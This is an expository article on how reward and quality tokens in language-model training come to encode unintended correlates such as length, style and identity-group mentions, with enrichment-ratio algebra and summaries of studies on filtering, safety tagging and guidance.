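# Spurious correlates learned by reward and quality tokens in language models

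## How reward and quality tokens are trained and used

A reward token, or quality token, is a marker that developers add to a language model's training text to record how good or bad a piece of that text is. After training, they place the marker for good text at the start of a new output, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed the marker in training. This lets a model learn from insults, leaked addresses and sloppy code while seldom producing them. But the model learns what "good" means only from examples, so it can also come to associate the marker with anything else the good examples share. If the inoffensive sentences in a corpus also tend to be short, the model will tend to write short sentences when given the marker. A spurious correlate is a feature like this, which occurs with a label but which the developers never meant the label to cover.

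### Next-token prediction

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the usual way to train one. The training program runs through a text x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. Over the whole text this maximizes

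log p(x) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Pretraining is the first and longest run of this training, and it uses web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later run on chosen data. To generate text, a program draws the next token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

The sum treats all text alike, so the model learns to imitate all of it, and it has to work out from the context which kind of text it is in. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a corpus that mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Write f for the source. An ordinary model's prediction is then a weighted average:

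p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

The last factor is the model's estimate of the source, and whoever writes the context controls it. A few Reddit-like sentences raise the weight on Reddit and make a Reddit-like continuation more likely. If the developers supply f as an input in both training and generation, the prediction no longer depends on this estimate and is simply p(next token | context, f). Training a model with such an input is called conditional training. A *conditioning token* is such an input written into the text as a marker for a property of the text. A user can later supply the marker to request that property.

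### Conditional training step by step

The idea predates its use for marking text as good or bad. CTRL, a 2019 language model, was trained on text that began with control codes for its source, such as a web address or a Reddit forum. In reinforcement learning, the 2021 decision transformer was trained on records of rewards, states and actions, and users then specified a high reward to get an action that goes with it.

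*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to human preferences, starting from the first step of pretraining.

1. Cut every document into segments. For prose a segment is a sentence, for Python code a line.
2. Give each segment a score with a *scorer*. In general a scorer can be a classifier, a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings), a set of rules or a person.
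3. Compare the score with a *threshold*, the score at or above which a text gets the good label.
4. Put a "good" token in front of each segment that reaches the threshold and a "bad" token in front of the rest. These are the *positive token* and the *negative token*. Leave a random 1% of segments without either.
5. Train on the result by ordinary next-token prediction.
6. To generate, start from the positive token, and set the probability of both tokens to zero from then on so that neither appears in the output.

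With s₁, …, sₙ for the segments of a document and c₁, …, cₙ for their tokens, step 5 maximizes log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ). Written out, this is

Σᵢ [ log p(cᵢ | all that precedes it) + log p(sᵢ | all that precedes it, cᵢ) ]

The second term trains the model to write text that fits its label, which is the purpose of the exercise. The first term trains it to guess the label of a segment it has not yet seen, from the text so far. This explains the blocking in step 6. A model that has learned to predict labels could otherwise emit a negative token halfway through an answer and carry on in that vein. Blocking both tokens has a side effect, though. The output carries one positive token at its head, whereas nearly every sentence in training had its own. For Python the researchers blocked only the negative token, let the model write a positive one before each new line, and stripped these out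 afterwards. (They blocked both when they ran a separate test of programming ability.)

Step 4 leaves 1% of segments untagged because the researchers conjectured that untagged text is out of distribution for a model trained only on tagged text. This mattered because they measured general ability partly by how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, whose text contains no such tokens. The change improved the match slightly and barely reduced output quality.

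Korbak and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. Each has its own *intended attribute*, the property that the trainers want the positive token to stand for.

| Intended attribute | Training text | Scorer | Score | Positive token if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic text | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Detoxify, a neural classifier of toxic comments | Minus the probability that the sentence is toxic | Probability is at most 0.00056 |
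| No personal information | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Scrubadub, which combines pattern rules with a program that recognizes names | Minus the number of detected items per character | Scrubadub detects nothing |
| Python in the standard PEP 8 style | 1.5 million files from GitHub | pycodestyle, a rule-based checker | Minus the number of violations per character | pycodestyle finds no violation |

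The published settings list the toxicity threshold as a positive number although the scores are negative, so the threshold makes sense only as a maximum probability of toxicity. That maximum is so low that a sentence gets the negative token even if Detoxify assigns it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic. The text under that token therefore includes a good deal that few readers would object to.

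### What the 2023 models did

All the models used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The researchers tested them without a prompt by drawing 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens from each model and averaging the scores. For toxicity, the ordinary model averaged 0.0141 and the model with conditioning tokens averaged 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. The score was still falling when training stopped. Detoxify both assigned the conditioning tokens and scored the samples, so the result shows that the model learned to write text that Detoxify rates as low in toxicity, but not how human readers would judge that text.

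Timing also mattered. On personal information, the model with tokens throughout pretraining scored 0.0013. The score was 0.0018 when feedback covered only the second half of training and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth.

*Filtering*, the obvious alternative to these tokens, means training only on text that the scorer rates at or above the threshold. Korbak and colleagues filtered whole documents by their average score, then made several passes over what remained to keep the number of training tokens equal. On Python style, filtering did better than conditional training, which uses the tokens. But in both the Python style and personal information tasks, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method they tried. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary training on tests of language understanding, but it did worse at writing working programs and produced somewhat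 less varied text. Adversarial prompts could still make every model produce bad text.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found some support for tagging over filtering in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on only the safest documents in a web corpus, then fine-tuned it on harmless arithmetic problems. Harmful requests succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on the whole corpus. They attribute this to the filtered model not having learned how to respond to unsafe text, since its training data contained none.

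### Forms a token can take

Two labels per sentence is one design among many, and later researchers have varied nearly every part of it.

A label can have more than two grades. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a project at NVIDIA, uses five, from "low" to "high". *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared coarse and fine grades by putting a score for educational value in front of each web page and training models of 1.5 billion parameters. Rounding the score to one of three levels made no noticeable difference. When the score was given to a tenth of a point, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, about the same reduction that web addresses gave.

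That seems to conflict with the results of Cui and colleagues, who got large gains from five coarse labels. Differences in testing may explain this. Fan and colleagues left the label empty when they tested their models, while Cui and colleagues supplied one and report that without it their model did about as well as an ordinary one. If so, a coarse label adds little to what the model learns overall, but helps when someone supplies the good label. The corpora also differed. Fan and colleagues used web pages from which low scorers had already been removed, so their three levels covered a narrow range.

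A label can cover a whole document or part of one. Korbak and colleagues found that tokens on single segments worked substantially better than tokens on whole documents. Cui and colleagues nevertheless label whole documents, and whole conversations in fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues tag only unsafe passages, inserting a negative tag throughout them at random positions amounting to 5% of the length.

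The marker can be a new symbol or ordinary words. A new symbol has no meaning before training, and it needs a new embedding, the vector of numbers by which the model represents a token. When Korbak and colleagues introduced their two tokens only at the fine-tuning stage, they started the embeddings near the average of all the others, but output quality still dropped notably for the first 100 million tokens. Ordinary words avoid this problem, but the model already has learned associations with them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used a new symbol for this reason, to mark a context in which a model of 120 billion parameters may behave unsafely. The unsafe behavior also appeared outside that context, and the symbol did no better than an inoculation prompt, a plain sentence in the training examples that asks for the unwanted behavior.

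Labels in plain language can also be much longer than a word. In a second version of their method, Cui and colleagues replaced the grade with one or two sentences on the document's strengths and faults. This raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 53.1 to 55.7, although the score on one of the two mathematics tests fell.

Training methods also differ in whether the model has to predict the label or only read it. Korbak and colleagues had it do both. Fan and colleagues left labels at the front of a text out of the loss, so their models only read them. A model that can predict a label can also serve as a detector, and Maini and colleagues use theirs this way during generation. A search procedure keeps several candidate continuations, checks how probable the unsafe tag is as the next token of each, and discards the half where the tag is most probable. From the rest it keeps the most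 probable text. This steers the model away from text it expects to be tagged unsafe, without ever asking it for good text.

### Tags in the recipes of 2025 and 2026

The 2023 experiments are small by present standards, and by themselves they provide little evidence of how such tokens behave in a large model. Korbak and colleagues already mention one follow-up, Google's PaLM 2, whose developers got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data. Training recipes published since then use tags for quality, reward and safety, mostly in research models and in robotics.

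Cui and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the fullest test of quality tokens. A language model scores each document on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and efficiency, and these five scores determine its overall grade. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch with grades on the mathematics and code portion of its data. The grades raised its benchmark average from 43.1 to 48.7 and its score on grade-school arithmetic problems from 35.8 to 50.2. They also continued training a 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens. The grades raised that model's score on one programming test by 10.3 points and lowered its score on another by 4.7. Korbak and colleagues wanted less toxic text, whereas Cui and colleagues wanted a more capable model and deliberately counted good style as part of quality.

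The full recipe of Maini and colleagues combines a safety tag and a search procedure with rewritten web pages, examples of refusals and lessons in ethics. It cut the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4%. The added data alone cut the rate to 20.0%, so the tag and the search procedure seem to account for the rest of the drop. The researchers also report a rate of about 8% when tagging began in pretraining and about 30% when it began in fine-tuning. Because the lower figure is close to that of the full recipe, this comparison may credit the tag with some of the effect of the other data. In the same line of work, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reuses the tag, as ordinary text with a 5% chance of appearing at each position, and varies when in pretraining the safety measures begin.

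Castillo and colleagues use the approach that differs most from a single good-or-bad label. Their 3-billion-parameter model receives a list of features for each stretch of text, drawn from a vocabulary of 844 and marked as present or absent. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the internal activity of another language model into recurring patterns, each with a short description in words. A separate encoder reads the list, and the text being written cannot alter what the encoder has read. The researchers also spliced documents together so that the preceding text would be a poor guide to what follows and the model would have to rely on the features. They used a large vocabulary to avoid committing to a few labels before training and discovering afterwards that they needed another. But labeling enough text to train without repetition would take about half as much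 computation as pretraining.

Robotics still uses the good-or-bad label almost unchanged. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A second network estimates how well a task is going. An action's advantage is its value compared with what that network expected, and each action gets a binary label based on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold. The model trains on good and bad attempts together. *DistAL* (2026) describes a similar robot whose label is written as the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". As in the earlier system, the threshold is set so that 30% of the labels are positive. A positive label therefore means that an action is among the better ones in the robot's data, however good or bad that data is overall.

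Quality scores can also be used to filter training data instead of tagging it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model with 196 billion parameters whose training texts begin with a line giving content type, language, domain and source, but not quality. The model was trained to predict that line for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, over a thousand times the whole training set of the 2023 experiments. After that, the line served only as input. For web pages, the developers used six scorers to rate quality and sorted the pages into five tiers. They discarded the bottom two tiers and sampled more heavily from the top.

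Whichever form the token takes, its developers choose the label and a scorer applies it, but the model receives neither the developers' intention nor the scorer's rules. Scrubadub, for example, counts the names of people, places and organizations as personal information. If the rule allows no detected items, a sentence that mentions Paris gets the negative token, just as a sentence containing someone's telephone number does. Korbak and colleagues meant the positive token to stand for respect for privacy, but a model trained on such labels may learn a different meaning.

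## What a token comes to encode, and when a correlate is spurious

A token's meaning to a trained model depends on which training texts were labeled with it, so developers can predict much of that meaning from the labels alone. The basic prediction takes one line of algebra, but it needs correcting because real models learn imperfectly and the user's prompt also affects their output.

### The enrichment ratio

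Let f be any feature that a text can have or lack, such as a mention of Paris or a length of under ten words. There are two ways to work out what share of a corpus has the feature and also carries the good label:

P(good) × P(f | good) = P(f) × P(good | f)

Here P(f | good) is the share of good texts that have the feature, and P(good | f) is the share of texts with the feature that get the good label. Dividing both sides by P(f) × P(good) gives a form of Bayes' rule:

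P(f | good) / P(f) = P(good | f) / P(good)

The left side is the *enrichment ratio*, which is how common the feature is under the token divided by how common it is overall. The right side contains only labeling rates, so developers can compute it before training. If the ratio differs from 1, the feature is a *correlate* of the token.

Suppose that 5% of the documents in a corpus mention an identity group, such as a religious minority. The scorer flags 20% of these documents and 5% of the rest as bad. For a corpus of 100,000 documents, the counts are as follows.

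| | All documents | Good token | Bad token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the group | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Do not mention it | 95,000 | 90,250 | 4,750 |
| Share that mention it | 5% | 4.2% | 17.4% |
| Enrichment ratio | 1 | 0.85 | 3.5 |

Mentions become slightly rarer under the good token but more than three times as common under the bad one. This asymmetry arises because P(good | f) cannot exceed 1, so no feature can have an enrichment ratio above 1 / P(good) under the good token. With 94% of documents labeled good, a feature can be at most 6% more common under the good token than overall, although it can also disappear entirely. A stricter threshold raises this limit. In the robots whose developers label 30% of actions positive, a feature can be up to 3.3 times as common under the positive label as overall.

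*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares flag rates by group for four pretraining data filters, using 72,659 sentences that at least one of the filters flagged. This set can show that the filters differ in how they treat a group, but calculating an enrichment ratio also requires the flag rates among all sentences, including those that no filter flagged.

The same rule applies at every step of generation:

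p(next token | context, good) = p(next token | context) × P(good | context, next token) / P(good | context)

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for how agents such as the decision transformer behave. An agent asked for a high reward repeats the recorded behavior, but weights each action by how often that reward followed it. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version for rewards on a continuous scale. For a language model, the formula means that the good token lowers the probability of a word whenever texts that continue with that word get the good label less often, even though the word itself may be harmless.

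In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) used Bayes' rule to work backwards from a sentence to the most likely of their model's source codes. For "Global warming is a lie." with a full stop, the top source was a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions. Without the full stop, it was a forum for simple explanations. Even a punctuation mark can therefore be a correlate of a token. Keskar and colleagues warn that their model learns only which associations go with which sources, not whether those associations are right or wrong.

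### From labels to what a model writes

The enrichment ratio describes a corpus. It takes a short argument to reach a conclusion about a model's output:

1. Training pushes the model toward the true distribution of text given the token.
2. Which token a text gets depends on the scorer and the threshold, and on the developers' intention only so far as the scorer captures it.
3. Text that the model writes under the token will therefore have each feature about as often as the training texts with that token did, whether or not the developers wanted the feature.

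Castillo and colleagues prove a precise version of the claim about training. Write C for the context, Y for the stretch of text that follows and F for the label. The expected loss on that stretch is

H(Y | C, F) + D

The first term is the entropy of the text given the context and the label, which no model can reduce. The second term, D, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the true distribution, with every correlate of the label in its true proportion. A model that learned the intended attribute and ignored the other correlates would have a higher loss. Castillo and colleagues wrote the proof for their lists of features, but it also holds for a single good-or-bad token.

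The claim about labels is true almost by construction, since a program assigns the tokens using only the score. The claim about training is therefore the easiest part of the argument to dispute. The proof identifies the minimum of the loss, but does not show that a model of limited size will reach it with limited data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an upper bound on the resulting error for their agents. The bound is inversely proportional to how often the requested reward occurs in the data. The part of the bound due to limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. By analogy, a token on 94% of documents should need much less training data to come close to its ideal meaning than a top grade that only 1% of documents receive. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors may be much smaller.

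The ratio in the formula is also undefined for a context that never occurs with the good label, because P(good | context) is zero. What a model writes after such a prompt therefore depends on how it generalizes.

### Why evidence about filtering applies to tokens

Imagine a perfect learner, a model that reaches the minimum of the loss, and suppose that each document has a single token. Given the good token, this model produces a document x with probability

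p(x | good) = p(x) / P(good) if the score of x reaches the threshold, and 0 otherwise

Discarding every document below the threshold leaves a corpus with exactly this distribution. A perfect learner trained on the filtered corpus would therefore write the same text as one trained on the full corpus and given the good token. If a filter removes most text in some dialect, a token based on the same scorer and threshold will make that dialect equally rare. This is useful because researchers have studied filters far more than tokens. The two methods also seem to learn at a similar pace, since Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive similar rates for agents given a reward label and agents trained only on the highest-scoring records.

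The equivalence does not hold when each sentence has its own token. Suppose every document in a corpus opens with a harmless sentence, half of them about politics and half about gardening. The next sentence is bad in 90% of the political documents and 10% of the gardening ones. A filter that removes every document with a bad sentence leaves a corpus in which only 10% of documents are about politics. With sentence tokens, both kinds of opening get the good token, so a perfect learner still opens with politics half the time and then continues with one of the rarer inoffensive political sentences.

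Another difference is that Korbak and colleagues supplied only one good token when generating prose. A model learns what to write without a token only from the untagged 1% of sentences, which include both good and bad ones. A perfect learner would therefore apply the token only to its first sentence, and later sentences would be as clean as those that usually follow a sentence like it. The real model's samples had low average toxicity, which suggests that toxic sentences cluster in certain documents, that the model also applied the token to later sentences, or both.

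Training with tokens and filtering also differ because models learn imperfectly. A model trained with tokens uses the same parameters for good and bad text, so what it learns from one affects how it writes the other. A model trained on filtered text is never trained on the bad text, and Maini and colleagues blame this gap for their filtered model's compliance with harmful requests. Studies of filtering are therefore good evidence of which features a scorer makes rarer, but weaker evidence of how closely a model will follow a token or what it will do after an unusual prompt.

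### Which correlates a model learns first

A real model may learn some correlates long before others. If it learned the intended attribute first, developers could stop training before it learned the rest. But the available evidence suggests that when the intended attribute is hard to recognize, models learn it after the other correlates.

Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, fine-tuned three models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to a million biomedical abstracts. To see what the models were learning, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts in several ways, each changing only one thing. One version moved the text to a topic outside biomedicine, another made its facts false, and others put the same content in casual language or rap. The difference between a model's average log-probability for the originals and for the rewrites measures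 how strongly it favors the original topic, facts or style.

Topic and style accounted for most of the improvement on the abstracts, and factual knowledge for only a small part. In the first ten or so tokens of a text, the models learned the topic and style of the abstracts within 1,000 to 10,000 documents. They learned facts slowly and steadily. When Zhang and Wu trained only 0.02% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model, it learned topic and style about as well as when they trained all of them, but it learned far fewer facts. A higher learning rate strengthened the preference for the topic and style but did not affect how the model learned facts.

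If tokens behave the same way, a token that marks good text will at first stand mainly for that text's topics and styles, and will only later encode attributes that depend on facts, such as truthfulness. With a small model or a short fine-tuning run, it may never encode these attributes. But Zhang and Wu didn't use tokens, and their models may have learned topics and styles faster because they already knew many of them from pretraining.

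A follow-up experiment is closer to training with a token. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, fine-tuned models on medical textbooks with a fixed prefix before every text. The models received the prefix as input but were not trained to predict it. The prefix was "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook." in one run and a random string of letters and digits in another. Before fine-tuning, the random string made technological words such as "CPU" more likely and medical words less likely. Afterwards it made medical words more likely, much as the informative sentence did.

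The rest of the model changed less than in ordinary fine-tuning. When the prefix was absent, the models' preference for medical topics barely changed from before fine-tuning. On general web text, the divergence between the original 7-billion-parameter model and the fine-tuned one was 0.036 with the informative prefix, compared with 0.082 after ordinary fine-tuning. The gradient, which indicates how strongly the training text changes the parameters, was also smaller at the start of training, with a norm of 1.13 instead of 1.93. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prefix "explains away" the topic, meaning that once the prefix predicts the topic, training does little to change the model's general predictions.

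This is direct evidence that a meaningless marker comes to represent what the texts it marks have in common. An important difference from training with good and bad tokens is that every text had the same prefix. If a topic is equally common under both tokens, its enrichment ratio is 1 and it is no more associated with one token than the other. Developers who add both tokens during fine-tuning on medical text might still find that either token makes the model write about medicine, because the model has seen the tokens nowhere else.

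Models can also pick up features that developers would not think to check. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), models learned to associate subject areas with syntactic templates, which are common sequences of parts of speech. The grammatical pattern of an instruction sometimes outweighed its meaning. Models could similarly learn to associate a good token with a template that is more common in good text than in bad.

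### What the prompt leaves open

Most people give a model a prompt, and a prompt settles many features in advance. If a user asks about a religious minority, the answer will mention that minority with or without the good token, and the drop from 5% to 4.2% no longer matters. The ratio that applies is the one among texts that fit the prompt c:

P(f | c, good) / P(f | c) = P(good | c, f) / P(good | c)

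Castillo and colleagues express the same limit for all features at once. Reading the label can lower the loss on a stretch of text by at most

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

This quantity is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the label tells us about the text beyond what the context already does. If the context already tells us everything the label would, the token has no effect. Zhang and Wu's findings are consistent with this, since the preference for the training topic was strongest in the first ten tokens, before the text itself had established the topic.

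A prompt can also expose a stronger correlation than the one in the whole corpus. Suppose 30% of the documents that mention the minority are first-person accounts by its members. The scorer flags 40% of these accounts and about 11% of the other documents on the subject, which keeps the subject's overall flag rate at 20%. First-person accounts then make up 0.30 × 0.60 / 0.80 = 22.5% of the documents that pass. So when a user asks about the minority, the good token makes first-person accounts 25% less common, whereas without a prompt it made mentions of the group only 15% less common.

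Developers can give a token more control by making the context less informative. When Castillo and colleagues did this by splicing documents, their measure of steerability for a 400-million-parameter model rose by 12.2% at the highest strength, with no change in fluency. But the proof applies to anything that correlates with a label, so a change that makes a model rely more on the label should also make it rely more on the label's unintended correlates.

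### Stronger guidance toward the token

Developers can push harder than the token alone does. Classifier-free guidance is a method that compares a model's predictions with and without a label and exaggerates the difference. With γ for its strength, the probability of the next token becomes proportional to

p(next token | context) × [P(good | context, next token) / P(good | context)]^γ

At γ = 1 this is ordinary generation with the good token. Larger values multiply the effect of the ratio.

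A larger γ would make no difference for complete documents. A finished document either reaches the threshold or doesn't, so its probability of being good is 1 or 0, and raising either number to a higher power leaves it unchanged. Guidance has an effect because programs apply it token by token, while the text is unfinished and its label uncertain. It therefore penalizes words that make a bad label more likely, even when the text could still turn out well.

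The identity-group example shows how large this effect could become. We can treat the decision to mention the group as a single choice at the start of a document. A document that mentions it has an 80% chance of a good label, compared with 95% for any other document. The odds of a mention are then the original odds, 5 to 95, times (0.80 / 0.95)^γ.

| Strength γ | Share of documents that mention the group |
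|---|---|
| 0 (no token) | 5.0% |
| 1 (ordinary token) | 4.2% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.9% |

For a perfect learner, guidance at strength 1 already excludes every document the scorer would flag. All the mentions that disappear at higher strengths would have come from documents the scorer accepts, so the extra guidance suppresses a correlate without improving the score.

Guidance most affects choices where the model was undecided. At strength 5, the factor in this example lowers a probability of 50% to 30%, but lowers 99% only to 98%. A prompt that firmly settles a feature therefore protects it, unless the guidance is strong enough to override it. Castillo and colleagues steer differently, by blending the features that their model predicts for its next stretch of text with a set that the user wants, but their published samples also show a label overwhelming a prompt. They asked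 their 3-billion-parameter model why Kobe beef is expensive while steering it toward loans and mortgages. At low strength it wrote about cattle breeding, and at full strength it described the beef as a high-risk trading asset.

### Where the correlations come from

The scorer in the example flags 20% of documents that mention the group and 5% of the others. At least three different situations could produce those rates, so we cannot infer the cause from an enrichment ratio alone.

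The feature and the attribute may really occur together. Suppose 20% of documents that mention the group are abusive, because people who want to insult it write many of them, and the scorer judges every document correctly. The good token still makes mentions of the group rarer because abusive text about it is common, and a better scorer would not change this.

Alternatively, the scorer may be wrong. Perhaps only 5% of documents are abusive, whether or not they mention the group, but the scorer also flags about 16% of the harmless documents that mention it. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) notes that automated toxicity classifiers have known biases against text with identity-related terms. A better scorer would remove this correlation.

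The correlation may also come from how the developers collected the corpus. Text that mentions the group may be no more abusive than other text on the web, but the developers may have collected it mostly from a few hostile forums. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a deliberate case, in which the researchers created a correlation solely by selecting from genuine restaurant reviews. They kept positive reviews that mentioned the ambiance and negative reviews that did not, and dropped the rest. A model trained on 4,038 such reviews learned to predict a positive opinion whenever ambiance came up.

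Chance is a milder form of the same problem, and its effect shrinks as a corpus grows. In a random sample of 1,000 documents, a feature with a true rate of 5% typically varies by about 0.7 percentage points, so a drop to 4.2% could easily be chance. In a million documents, it varies by about 0.02 points. Chance matters for small fine-tuning sets and rare features. But a larger corpus from the same hostile forums would have the same bias.

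### Testing whether a correlate is spurious

Not every correlate of a label is spurious. Toxicity is strongly correlated with a toxicity label, and nobody would call that correlation spurious. The definition in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) is therefore too broad. It counts a label and an attribute as spuriously correlated if P(label | attribute) differs from P(label), which for the good label is the same as an enrichment ratio other than 1.

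A correlate is *spurious* if an intervention can change it in a text while the text keeps the intended attribute. For example, if a harmless sentence about one religious group stays harmless when an editor substitutes another group's name, the name is not part of what makes the sentence harmless. A person, or at least something other than the original scorer, has to judge whether the attribute survived, because the test may be meant to find the scorer's errors.

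Ravuru and Srivastava use such edits in an automatic procedure for text classifiers. One language model proposes features as short pieces of code that return true or false for any text. A statistical stage keeps the features that correlate with a label, corrects for the number tested, and repeats the test on separate data to filter out chance correlations. Another language model then makes a small edit to a text that removes the feature but preserves the meaning. The code confirms that the feature is gone, and a third model checks that the meaning is preserved. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops significantly across many such pairs, the classifier was relying on the feature.

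They applied this to MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other, contradict it or do neither. The word "never" nearly triples the odds that a pair is labelled "contradiction". Of ten features that passed the statistical stage, they confirmed that a classifier based on the language model BERT relied on nine, and one based on the related model RoBERTa relied on six. On a separate task, classifying opinions as positive or negative, they found no feature that the classifier relied on. So a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a given model uses it, which limits the argument from the enrichment ratio. But this evidence comes from classifiers. A model that generates text has to predict every word, so it may pick up correlates that a classifier can ignore.

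Matched texts, which differ only in the feature being tested, can help developers trace a spurious correlate of a token to its cause. If the label changes with the feature, the scorer is reacting to the feature. Otherwise, the correlation must come from real co-occurrence or from how the corpus was collected.

Developers can run a similar check on the trained model by measuring how much the good token raises the probability of each text in a pair. If the model has learned perfectly, the token raises both probabilities equally whenever both texts get the good label. This is true even if the feature is rarer in good text because of real co-occurrence, so the check can't detect that kind of correlate. To find it, developers also have to generate many texts under the token and count how often the feature appears.

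The method depends on changing one feature at a time. In Zhang and Wu's study, human judges found that about 95% of ChatGPT's rewrites followed the instructions, but Zhang and Wu note that style and content sometimes overlap, as with technical terminology. If no edit can remove a feature without also changing the intended attribute, the test gives no reason to call the feature spurious.

Style guides are the hard case because style, usually the first example people give of a spurious correlate, can be the intended attribute. In Korbak and colleagues' Python task, the intended attribute is compliance with PEP 8, which limits line length, among other things. Splitting an overlong line can make code compliant without changing what the program does, so line length is part of the intended attribute for this token. For a token meant to stand for correct programs, line length would be spurious,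 because the same edit would not affect correctness.

Even the PEP 8 token can have spurious correlates. If programmers who follow the guide also tend to write web applications, the good token will make web applications more likely, although any kind of program can comply. Whether a line violates PEP 8 can depend on the lines before it, so changing one line may alter the label of another. Comparisons of matched texts therefore have to cover the whole file.

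Whether a correlate is spurious therefore depends on what the developers meant the token to stand for. Cui and colleagues scored writing style, so a preference for polished prose is at least partly intended under their top grade, but it would be spurious under Korbak and colleagues' toxicity token. Developers need to state the intended attribute before they look at a model's output, because otherwise they could call any correlate intended after the fact.

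## Length, style and source

Length is the easiest correlate of a quality label to measure, since a program can count words without judging them. Length can affect a label through the scorer, the way developers add up a score, and whether they label sentences or whole documents.

### How length enters a label

Reward models tend to give long answers higher scores. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three collections of paired answers: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and artificial dialogues in which a prompt had made one answer worse (RLCD). The correlations between reward and length were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. In all three collections, the longer answer was the better one only slightly more often than chance, so the reward models seem to have amplified a weak tendency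 in their data.

A token based on such a scorer would also correlate with length, and a stricter threshold would make the texts that get the positive token longer on average. Suppose that reward and length both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.72. If the top half of texts by reward get the positive token, their average length is 0.57 standard deviations above the overall average. If only the top fifth get it, their average length is 1.01 standard deviations above.

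The way a score is calculated can also make it depend on length. Adding a point for every relevant fact favors long texts, and subtracting a point for every fault favors short ones. Dividing by length removes this trend but makes the scores of short texts erratic. One fault is a rate of 2 per 100 characters in a 50-character sentence, but only 0.2 in a 500-character paragraph. If there is a maximum permitted rate, long texts nearly always pass when the usual fault rate is below it. When the usual rate is above it, long texts nearly always fail, but a short one can pass by luck.

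Korbak and colleagues divided their scores for personal information and Python style by length. This has no effect on the labels, because their positive token requires a score of zero. A longer sentence is still less likely to get the positive token, since it has more chances to contain a name or a telephone number.

Suppose each word has an independent 2% chance of being an item the scorer detects, and the corpus contains equal numbers of 10-, 20- and 40-word sentences.

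| Sentence length | Share with the positive token | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 82% | 1.27 |
| 20 words | 67% | 1.04 |
| 40 words | 45% | 0.69 |

The average sentence has 23.3 words in the whole corpus and 20.4 under the positive token. Real names cluster in certain sentences, which would weaken the effect but should not change its direction. In Python, length also counts directly, because the style guide limits most lines to 79 characters.

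The document filter of Korbak and colleagues affects length differently from the token, because it averages the scores of all the sentences in a document. For personal information, it allows an average of 0.000286 items per character. A document with one name, in a sentence of 100 characters, therefore passes if it has at least 35 sentences. If the name is in a sentence of 20 characters, the document needs at least 175. So the token favors short sentences, while the filter can keep a long document with a name that would exclude a short one.

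The way a program generates text can also change its length. Documents in the personal information task average about 1,700 tokens. If a sentence has 25 tokens, a document has about 68 sentences, and the chance that it ends after any given one is about 1.5%. When another sentence follows, it starts with a conditioning token 99% of the time. The researchers blocked both conditioning tokens when generating prose, so the model could only end the text or write an untagged sentence. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would then stop after each sentence about 60% of the time. The real models may have behaved differently, and the researchers kept every sample between 10 and 128 tokens. But developers who measure length under a token should check that blocking isn't causing their results.

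### Output length in models conditioned on quality

The clearest measurements of length come from SteerLM, a method of attribute-conditioned fine-tuning. People rate answers on several attributes, and a model learns to predict those ratings. Developers use this model to label a larger set of conversations, then fine-tune a language model to write each answer given the prompt and the labels. When they prompt the fine-tuned model, they include the ratings they want the answer to have.

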